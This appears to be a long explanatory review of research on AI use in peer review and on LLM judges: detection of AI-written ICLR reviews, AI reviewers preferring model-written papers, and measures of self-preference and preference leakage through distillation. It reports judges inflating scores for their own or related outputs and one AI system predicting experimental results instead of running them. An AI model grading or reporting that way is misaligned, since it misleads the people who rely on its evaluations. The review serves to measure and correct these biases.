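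Pangram's detector rarely mistakes plainly human text for AI writing. It labelled none of more than 10,000 reviews from ICLR 2022, before chatbots were widely used, as fully AI-generated. Reviews written by a model are harder to distinguish from reviews that a person wrote and a model polished. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector with another on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 32% as AI-refined, while the other classified 5% as fully generated and 61% as refined. Nobody knows the true labels, so the figure of 21% is one detector's estimate and could be well above the real share. Both detectors found AI involvement in more than half of the reviews.

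Authors at ICLR had not chosen these reviewers, and a reviewer who used AI gained time rather than a publication. Reviewers had two weeks to read five papers each. Most papers also had reviews that were not AI-generated. If 21% of reviews were AI-generated and were spread randomly across papers, only about one in 500 papers with four reviews would have had only AI-generated ones. But extra reviewers help less if they raise the same points, and *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in both content and wording. The overlap also rose between reviews that a detector had not flagged, which may mean undetected AI use or some other change in how people review.

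ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the review. Responding to complaints, it said that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own submissions rejected. It then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee decisions, which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated this as one possible sign of low quality. In its retrospective, ICLR said it would exclude reviewers who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews from future pools. Requiring two detectors to agree and a person to check the review protects honest reviewers from false accusations but will miss some generated reviews.

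For the current round, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to generate or edit part of a review to attach the assessment they first wrote themselves. This addresses where the verdict came from more directly than disclosure does, because an area chair can compare the reviewer's own judgment with the finished review. It still relies on reviewers to admit that they used a model, and they could also have a model write the "original" assessment.

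A stricter rule has the same weakness. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, barred some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models at all. It used watermarked copies of papers to catch offenders and rejected 497 papers linked to 506 reviewers who had broken rules they had agreed to, according to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. Even so, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a model, in an anonymous survey reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). ICML had assigned some reviewers at random to the ban or to a policy that allowed limited help, and the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. That is mildly reassuring about polishing and help with reading, but it is little evidence about reviews that a model writes from start to finish, which neither policy allowed.

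### Whether AI reviewers prefer AI-written papers

The most striking evidence of favouritism comes from a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025). A system built on DeepSeek models wrote papers using the keywords of 100 human papers submitted to ICLR. A DeepSeek model then reviewed both sets, and a paper needed an average score of 6 out of 10 to be accepted. The reviewer accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. The average scores were close, at 6.21 and 5.94, but so many papers scored near the threshold that a small difference changed many decisions.

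Human judges did not share this preference. Li and colleagues gave them the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead, and they chose the human paper as better in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. These were the pairs where the AI reviewer was most likely to be wrong, so the result doesn't measure how often it erred overall. A more basic flaw in the AI papers was that the system, to save time, had predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. The reviewer saw only the text and accepted most of the papers anyway.

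Real conferences give a weaker result. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if a detector attributed more than 15% of its text to a language model. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, the average ratings looked like this:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

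AI-assisted reviews seem to give AI-assisted papers an extra 0.38 points. But the papers in the two rows differ in quality, so Sharma and colleagues also compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same paper. The extra fell to 0.096 points, with a p-value of 0.058, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. AI-assisted reviews gave weak papers of every kind higher scores than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. The comparison included only a few hundred AI-assisted papers, so a small real preference remains possible.

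When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write entire reviews, it gave almost every paper a 6 or 7. Scores like these help weak papers most, whoever wrote them, because a paper that people would rate 3 gains at least three points, while one they would rate 6 gains at most one. GPT-4o is an old model, but the example shows how a failure to tell good work from bad can look like favouritism.

In Pangram's ICLR figures, by contrast, AI-generated reviews rated fully AI-generated papers about a point lower than fully human-written ones. This comparison has the same problem as the first table of averages, because the AI-generated papers may have been worse.

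Experiments that change the writing and keep the research fixed avoid this problem. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text in human-written papers, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers using each paper's source text and an AI review of it. This raised AI scores by 0.45 points, an increase the researchers attribute to style. Both results suggest that AI reviewers score model-like prose modestly higher, by enough to matter for papers near a threshold.

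The preference does not seem to depend on the reviewer recognising its own work. Li and colleagues found the same patterns when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 reviewed the papers written by DeepSeek models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also reports that models prefer model-written text but show no detectable extra preference for their own. If so, using a judge from another company would not remove this particular bias.

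Disclosing AI use can lower a paper's ratings, whereas AI-written style can raise them. Leysen and colleagues changed only each ICLR paper's statement about AI use. Saying that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any of the six reviewers' ratings, but all six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. A statement that an AI agent had run the experiments and drafted the paper, with the authors checking each step, significantly lowered three reviewers' ratings. In a simulation where one of those three decides alone, adding that honest statement led to the rejection of 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than a second review without it. Authors would then have an incentive to let a model polish the prose and say little about what else it did.

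### Research systems that review their own papers

Some developers now build the author and reviewer into one system. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, comes up with ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. Its reviewer writes five reviews and then makes a decision as area chair. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI reviewer's decisions with ICLR's and found it about as accurate as human reviewers. On papers from 2025, both had a balanced accuracy of 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ICLR's accepted papers that a reviewer would accept and the share of its rejected papers that the reviewer would reject.

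The automated reviewer and human reviewers made very different mistakes, which the average doesn't show. The automated reviewer passed 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and turned down 17% of those it had accepted. Human reviewers, measured at another conference, passed 17% of the rejected papers and turned down 52% of the accepted ones. A system that judges its own papers most needs to catch the bad ones, and the automated reviewer was worse at this than people were.

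Yamada and colleagues used the AI reviewer's scores as evidence that papers improve as the underlying models improve, but newer models could also be better at writing what the reviewer likes. Their test with human reviewers is more informative. They picked three of the system's most promising papers and sent them to an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, where reviewers knew that some papers were AI-generated but not which. One paper scored well enough to get in, though the team itself judged that none would have met the main conference's standard.

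The risk grows when the review also guides the next draft. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system in which an AI reviewer's comments guide up to five revisions and the same reviewer scores each version. Its developers first checked the reviewer on 650 ICLR papers, where it matched the conference's decision 76.2% of the time. That check was sensible, but accuracy on ordinary papers does not guarantee accuracy on papers repeatedly revised to satisfy that reviewer. Revision can still bring real improvements. When Li and colleagues had people check AI papers that a model had revised after AI reviews, 81 of the 174 problems that editing could fix had improved.

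Adding a second AI judge is not enough to validate the first, because two judges that favor the same style of prose would also agree with each other. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had Gemini and Claude score 75 AI-generated papers and took their strong agreement, a correlation of 0.907, as evidence that automated evaluation is reliable.

Agents4Science went further by adding human experts, who reviewed the 79 papers with the highest AI scores without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers used both sets of reviews to choose the 48 papers they accepted. On the six-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 2.73 points, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5. The experts could catch papers that the models had overrated, but they never saw the 174 papers below the cut-off, so a good paper that the models had underrated would have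 gone unnoticed. The organisers also ran an automatic web search for every reference in every submission, because polished writing can't hide an invented reference from such a search. It flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the papers.

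## Measuring whether a judge model favours its own outputs

A judge model that often picks its own answers may be biased, or it may have written better answers. Researchers have developed several measurements to tell these two cases apart, most of them in response to an objection to an earlier one.

### Counting the judge's votes for itself

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Acting as a judge, each model then read an article and two unlabelled summaries, one of them its own, and answered "1" or "2" to pick the better summary.

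A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next. The researchers used the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" to measure how strongly it preferred its own summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. They asked every question twice, with the summaries in both orders, and averaged the results. This was important because Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and GPT-4 in 25%.

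All three judges favoured their own summaries most strongly when the rival summary was written by a person. They also contradicted one another. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average vote of 0.6 against GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5's votes matched, it would give its own summaries an average of 0.4 against GPT-4's. In the experiment, any two judges' average votes for their own summaries added up to more than 1, so at least one of the two overrated its own summaries, though the sum doesn't show which.

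Panickssery and colleagues suspected that judge models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 identified which summaries it had written with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then used 500 articles to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and both exceeded 90% accuracy. The models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them.

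The judges slightly preferred the summaries written before fine-tuning to those written after it, so better writing probably does not explain the higher votes. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, also fell on the same line, so the link did not depend on training for recognition. Panickssery and colleagues still did not claim to have proved a cause.

A more basic weakness of the raw vote is that it doesn't separate bias from quality. A judge that wrote the better summary in 80% of cases should vote for itself in 80% of cases. News summaries have no ground truth, so nobody could say how often an unbiased judge would have voted for itself.

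### Comparing the votes with ground truth

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, ran the test on maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs, where a computer can check the answers. Eleven judges from three model families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The informative comparisons are those with exactly one correct answer, because the judge then has a right choice.

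When strong models chose their own answers, those answers were usually correct. In these maths comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B, the best performer among the judges, was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task.

But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer in 86% of cases on maths and 73% on knowledge questions. Both results can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 comparisons and it always votes for itself in those. Even if it also votes for itself in 86% of the other four, more than 96% of its votes for itself are correct. The high figure therefore reflects the model's skill at maths, even though it misses most of its own mistakes.

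This tendency to favour an answer that ground truth says is wrong or worse is unearned self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula that separates it from the judge's other mistakes. It has three inputs:

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better.
- LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the judge's average vote for its own answer when that answer is better.
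- ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the judge's average vote for its own answer when that answer is worse.

The judge's overall vote for itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. A perfect judge's vote would equal Acc, so the bias is the difference between the two:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is credit the judge gave itself without earning it, and the second is merit it failed to recognise. Take a judge with Acc = 0.6, LSP = 0.9 and ILSP = 0.4:

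| | Own answer is better | Own answer is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average vote for own answer | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Vote a perfect judge would give | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to the bias | 0.6 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.06 | 0.4 × (0.4 − 0) = +0.16 |

The bias is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. The judge gives itself 0.70 of the vote and deserves 0.60.

A judge with a bias of zero can still give its own answers unearned credit. If this judge's LSP were about 0.73, the unrecognised merit would also be 0.16, which would cancel the unearned credit and bring the bias to zero. The judge would still give its own worse answers 0.4 of the vote. This is why Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on ILSP.

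Open-ended tasks have no ground truth, so measuring bias requires a substitute. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure bias as the gap between the score a judge gives its own answer and the score from a "gold judgment". Roytburg and colleagues, who reused their data, describe the gold judgments as majority votes by three other AI models. If so, the measured bias depends on whether those models share the judge's preferences.

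### Subtracting how the judge treats other wrong answers

Even with perfect ground truth, the formula can indicate favouritism where there is none. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad and picks at random has an LSP and an ILSP of 0.5. If its own answers are better in only 30% of comparisons, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20. The result is positive because the judge picks its own answers more often than they are better, even though it has no preference for them.

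Real judges are most likely to be guessing on the questions used to measure ILSP, because they got those questions wrong themselves and a model often can't recognise a solution to a problem it can't solve.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. Whenever a judge's answer was worse than a rival's, they looked for a third model whose answer to the same question was also worse than that rival's. The judge then compared the third model's answer with the rival's, so the question was just as hard but neither answer was the judge's own. Subtracting this vote from ILSP leaves the part that depends on who wrote the answer.

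In the worked example, ILSP was 0.40. If the judge gives another model's equally wrong answer 0.35, only 0.05 of that 0.40 comes from favouring its own output. Since the judge's answers are worse in 40% of comparisons, this adds 0.02 to its overall vote for itself.

The researchers reran the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen teams. They used 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. These are some of the results:

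| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-ended requests | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Code | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

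The control changes which judges look risky. On code, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates of the eleven judges but the largest excess. A developer who picked a judge by the raw rate could have chosen the one that most favoured its own code.

Roytburg and colleagues describe their study's best-known number, 89.6%, in two different ways. In the abstract, they attach it to the findings that remain statistically significant. In the introduction, they write that uncertainty in the judge accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and in the conclusion that only 10.4% exceeds the control. The detailed results support the introduction, since the percentage reductions for the 50 combinations of judge and task outside news summaries average 89.6%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also cites the figure in that sense.

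So most of what earlier studies measured was uncertainty, and about half of their findings lose statistical significance. The nine-tenths reduction in self-preference is an average across judges. It includes some whose preference reversed, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%, and others that kept a third or more of it. The excess in points is easier to interpret.

The reversal for GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it looks. Its control summaries came from three newer models, Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, and GPT-5 judged which summaries were worse. Two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally bad, so GPT-4 may have voted for the newer models' summaries because they were better than its own. The result also doesn't refute the earlier observation that GPT-4 and its rivals disagreed with one another, each in its own favour.

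The matching is more reliable on maths and code, because both answers are wrong. The results changed little when Roytburg and colleagues matched more strictly, for example by using only models of similar overall accuracy, or when they left out control answers from the judge's own model family.

The subtraction isolates the effect of authorship, but it can hide scoring errors that have other causes. In the earlier invented example, the judge shared 15 false claims with one candidate model. If the control answers repeat those claims, the judge passes them too, and the subtraction shows no self-preference, although that candidate's score is still 15 points too high. A developer who wants to know how wrong the scores are should compare them with ground truth, and use the control to help explain the error.

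### Measuring without labelled answers

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) handle tasks without ground truth by comparing answers of about the same quality, so nobody has to know which is better. They collected 20 models' answers to 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

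Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured how often the model chose its own answer in both orders. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the two answers.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 firmly chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%, a self-preference of −0.23. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to zero, so self-preference is not a general property of judge models. A developer who marked down every self-assigned score would increase the error for models that favour others.

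Scoring the answers cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators, but quality control was looser. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the difference at which scores were still treated as equal. Three human experts grouped a deliberately difficult selection of answers by quality, and the automatic method agreed with them on 79.8% of pairs.

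Yang and colleagues say that their baseline also removes general preferences for a style or length, but its definition does not support this. Either of the two outside answers can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for indecision, but if a judge favours long answers and also writes them, the result still counts that preference as self-preference.

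The method also requires judges that can tell better answers from worse ones. Four of the 20 models did little better than chance at picking the better of two answers with very different scores, so their self-preference figures mean little. Two of the four, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, are capable reasoning models that may have done poorly because the test required a one-letter reply.

Another approach compares judges instead of answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the ranks it gets from other judges. Because the answer is the same, its quality cannot explain a difference in rank. A model that writes excellent answers does not look biased for ranking them highly if the other judges do too, and the method can still detect self-preference in a model that writes poor ones. It assumes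 that the other judges, taken together, are a fair standard.

### Measuring self-preference with rubrics

A rubric gives the judge no rival answer to vote against, so it needs a different measure. For each model whose outputs the judge grades, Pombal and colleagues calculate the judge's false-positive rate (how often it passes a criterion that the output fails). They then take a ratio:

self-preference ratio = false-positive rate on the judge's own outputs ÷ average false-positive rate on unrelated models' outputs

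"Unrelated" excludes models of the same family. Dividing by the rate for unrelated models corrects for general leniency, much as Roytburg's subtraction does, so a judge that is equally lenient to all models gets a ratio of 1. A ratio of 2 means that the judge overlooks failures in its own outputs twice as often as in those of unrelated models. Replacing the numerator with the average rate for other models in the judge's family gives a ratio for family preference.

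Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges on three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 distinct tests, and the judge had to predict whether the code would pass each test. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. HealthBench has no ground truth, so they used the majority vote of five judge models instead.

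On IFEval, eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. On LiveCodeBench, eight were clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio there was 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. Four judges show how to read such a number:

| Judge | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Same for unrelated models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36 points |
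| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% (396 of 1,042) | 22.3% | 1.7 | 16 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% (1,629 of 2,095) | 57.9% | 1.3 | 20 points |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% (60 of 953) | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1 point |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku overlooked the same share of their own failures, but GPT-5's ratio is about twelve times larger because it made far fewer mistakes on other models' code. A ratio of error rates grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero, so a judge that makes very few errors can still have an alarming ratio. A judge that wrongly passed 2 in 1,000 of its own failures and 1 in 10,000 of other models' failures would also have a ratio of 20, even though hardly anyone would need to worry about error rates that low.

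GPT-5's result is a concern because it missed 38% of its own failures, a high rate. Its 97% accuracy hides this because the 128 wrong passes are about 0.2% of its roughly 70,000 verdicts, most of which concerned other models' code.

The effect on benchmark scores also depends on how often a model fails. GPT-5 failed few tests, so its wrong passes as a judge would raise its own score by only about 2 points out of 100, and an average unrelated model's by less than half a point. Llama 4 Maverick's would raise its own score by about 28 points and an average unrelated model's by about 12. It would therefore distort the ranking far more despite its ratio of just 1.3, partly because its own code failed more often. These estimates ignore correct code that the judge wrongly failed.

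Small samples also make the ratio imprecise. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong passes among 32 failures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, which is consistent with either strong self-preference or the opposite. Anyone reporting a ratio should include both error rates and the counts.

GPT-5's failures might also be harder to spot than those of weaker models. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping outputs by how accurately all 12 judges graded them. In the three harder groups, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15. In the easiest group, it was zero because GPT-5 caught all its own failures. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of that model's apparent bias.

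A stricter check used only tests that two models had both failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. Test difficulty therefore explains part of GPT-5's ratio but not all of it. The check isn't perfect, because one program can fail a test through an obvious bug and another through a subtle one.

On HealthBench, six ratios were clearly above 1 and four were clearly below. Pombal and colleagues also calculated how much each judge moved the final scores, after allowing for its general leniency. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, raised its own by 10.9. A few points can change the ranking of leading models. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about following instructions.

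These HealthBench figures may be slightly too low. The five models whose votes replaced ground truth included one from each judge's family, so leniency shared within a family could bias the standard used to assess the judges. When the researchers removed each judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

### Familiarity, length and self-recognition

One proposed explanation is that judges favour familiar text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, so text the model would be likely to write itself has low perplexity. Koki Wataoka and colleagues argued in 2024 that judges favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. On this account, a judge's own answers score well because they usually have the lowest perplexity.

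If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the preference should disappear when the judge's own outputs are compared with equally familiar ones. Pombal and colleagues tested this on the nine judges whose perplexity they could measure. Among the most familiar quarter of outputs, the combined ratio was 0.94 on IFEval, 1.03 on HealthBench and 1.48 on code. Familiarity could therefore account for nearly all the self-preference on IFEval and HealthBench, which was small to begin with, but not for the self-preference on code. Results for the less familiar outputs are unreliable because few of them were the judge's own.

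The ratio rose with output length on some tasks. For a judge's own code, it went from 0.90 in the shortest quarter to 5.32 in the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no clear trend. Longer programs give a judge more places to miss a bug, so difficulty may again explain the rise for code.

Self-recognition fits the results on code best. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written an output, then grouped the judge's own outputs by its answer. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. The gap was smaller on HealthBench, at 1.01 and 0.78, and negligible on IFEval. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between self-recognition and self-preference when the judge's own answer was wrong.

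These correlations do not show that a judge favours an answer because it recognises the answer as its own. It may identify an answer as its own and pass it for the same reason, that the answer appears correct. The judge sees no author names in these experiments. Adding them can also change verdicts, but that is a separate effect.

Shared mistakes, like the one about salt and ice, could explain why a judge model favours its own outputs even when it doesn't recognise them. A reader commenting on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Panickssery's study, pointed out that a judge has to work out its own answer to check another, and two copies of one model will tend to reach the same answer.

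Roytburg's data allow a rough test of this idea. In one version of the control, the researchers kept only other models' answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's. If a shared wrong result were the only cause, the judge should treat both answers alike. Averaged over maths, code and knowledge questions, eight of eleven judges showed no excess preference for their own answers. The other three did, by 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. Something besides the final answer, perhaps the way the model set out its reasoning, influenced these three judges.

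Experiments with reasoning also suggest more than one cause. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step first, as one would expect if they had been guessing before. With Roytburg's control, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen judges showed a larger excess after reasoning. Pombal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval at its default setting and at high reasoning effort. At high effort, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. Reasoning seems to have helped this judge more with other models' failures than with its own.

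### What remains after the controls

After all these corrections, a smaller effect remains for some combinations of judge and task. In Roytburg's results, it is most consistent in the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B still showed an excess of 10 to 20 points on maths, code and knowledge questions, though the maths figure comes from only about 20 wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B showed an excess of 23 points on knowledge questions and 9 on code, but none on maths. GPT-5's preference for its own code is the largest remaining effect among tests with ground truth. Its preference on IFEval was too uncertain to establish.

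Developers therefore have to measure self-preference in the judge they are using, on the kind of task it will grade. They can't apply one published figure to every task. They have also moved on to newer models than any of these judges, and a figure for GPT-5 is a poor guide to its successors.

Distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 35%, the gap in the worked example, takes roughly 1,500 wrong answers from the judge's own model and as many from other models if the verdicts are simple passes and fails. Using the same questions for both can reduce that number. A gap as large as GPT-5's on code would show up with a few dozen of each. Strong models make few mistakes on easy questions, so the test set has to be hard enough for the judge's own model to fail often.

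## Tracing a hidden link between the judge and the model's training data

The tests for self-preference require knowing which outputs are the judge's own. Another company's model would be treated as unrelated to the judge even if it had been trained on the judge's answers. Of all AI grading arrangements, this one is most like Hyung-In Moon's use of pseudonyms, although the disguise can be unintentional. A developer may download a set of prompts and answers without asking which model wrote them.

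Developers call this kind of training distillation. The model that writes the training answers is the generator, or teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. If the generator later grades the student, or a relative of the generator does, the student's scores may come out too high. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named the problem (they are a different team from the Li, Gu and colleagues who simulated AI reviewers). They distinguish three ways in which the generator and the judge can be related:

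- **Same model:** GPT-4o writes the training answers and later grades the student.
- **Inheritance:** either the judge or the generator descends from the other, through further fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
- **Same family:** the judge and the generator are versions or sizes of one developer's model, which usually share a design and much of their original training text.

### Three generators that also judge

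Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts from a public collection and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer them. They then fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers. They used the base versions of these models because the ready-made chat versions might already have learned from some other model. Each base model therefore produced three students that differed only in whose answers they had learned from.

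The students answered 500 difficult questions from the benchmark Arena-Hard and 805 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0. Judges then compared the students' answers in pairs. For each pair of students, the preference leakage score uses the verdicts of the two generators that trained them:

excess = (win rate from own generator − average of both judges' win rates) ÷ that average

preference leakage score = average of the two students' excesses

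Suppose each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60%, while the other judge gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so the win rate from the judge that generated the student's training data is 10 points higher, or 20% above the average. The same holds for the other student, so the score is 20%.

In a real case, GPT-4o and Gemini each scored their own student higher than the other's on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1%, and Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The score was 18.4%.

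| Judges, each with its own student | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Both pairs with high scores include Gemini. To see which judge was responsible, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the human majority verdicts, Gemini showed the most bias towards its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

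The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama mean that the two judges largely agreed on how their students compared. Perhaps neither favoured its own student, but the scores would also be low if both favoured the same one.

The scores are fairly stable when the experiment is repeated, but they depend on the judge's instructions. Rewording the Arena-Hard prompt raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, so a difference of a few points between two conditions means little.

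### What makes the leakage larger or smaller

Li and colleagues ran most of their follow-up tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. These are the average scores over both benchmarks:

| Link between judge and student | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, using the same prompts it had learned from | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, using new prompts | 22.3% |
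| A close relative of the judge wrote them (judges: GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them (judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |
| The student learned from the judge's choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |
| The student saw four of the judge's answers in its prompt, without training on them | −2.7% |

The results for students of students matter most to an auditor. The preference was almost as strong after a second round of distillation, so an auditor who checks only which model wrote the training data can miss the link.

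The low score for distant relatives is harder to interpret. Those judges shared less with the generators, but they were also older and weaker, and a judge that often guesses will show less of any preference it has.

Learning from the judge's choices had a much smaller effect than learning from its text. To test the effect of the choices, Li and colleagues first trained the model on human-written answers and then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. This suggests that most of the leakage comes from imitating the generator's writing.

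Even a small share of generated text can be enough to produce the effect. Li and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and replaced part of it with answers from people or a mixture of other models. The score rose as the share of original generated text increased from 10% to 70%, and they found no threshold below which the effect clearly disappeared.

Smaller students tended to have higher scores, though not consistently. In the Qwen-2.5 family, scores averaged 31.1% for the smallest model (0.5 billion weights), 35.4% for the 3-billion model and 27.9% for the 14-billion one. The 3-billion model reached 50.7% on Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly pick up surface features that recur in the training answers, such as their format.

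Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on programming and writing. A developer who finds that a judge grades maths fairly therefore can't assume that it grades essays fairly.

### Favouring students without recognising them

Judges did not seem able to recognize answers from their student models, the models trained on their outputs. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether a given answer came from its student, or which of two answers did. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than a coin toss. Yet BERT, a much smaller and older language model, learned to identify which of three students had written an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students' answers carried traces of their teachers, and a judge could respond to those traces without being able to identify their source.

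Some of the traces were stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and the earlier Gemini, the same changes reduced the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The rewriting model also adds some of its own style to every answer, so these figures only roughly measure how much style contributes.

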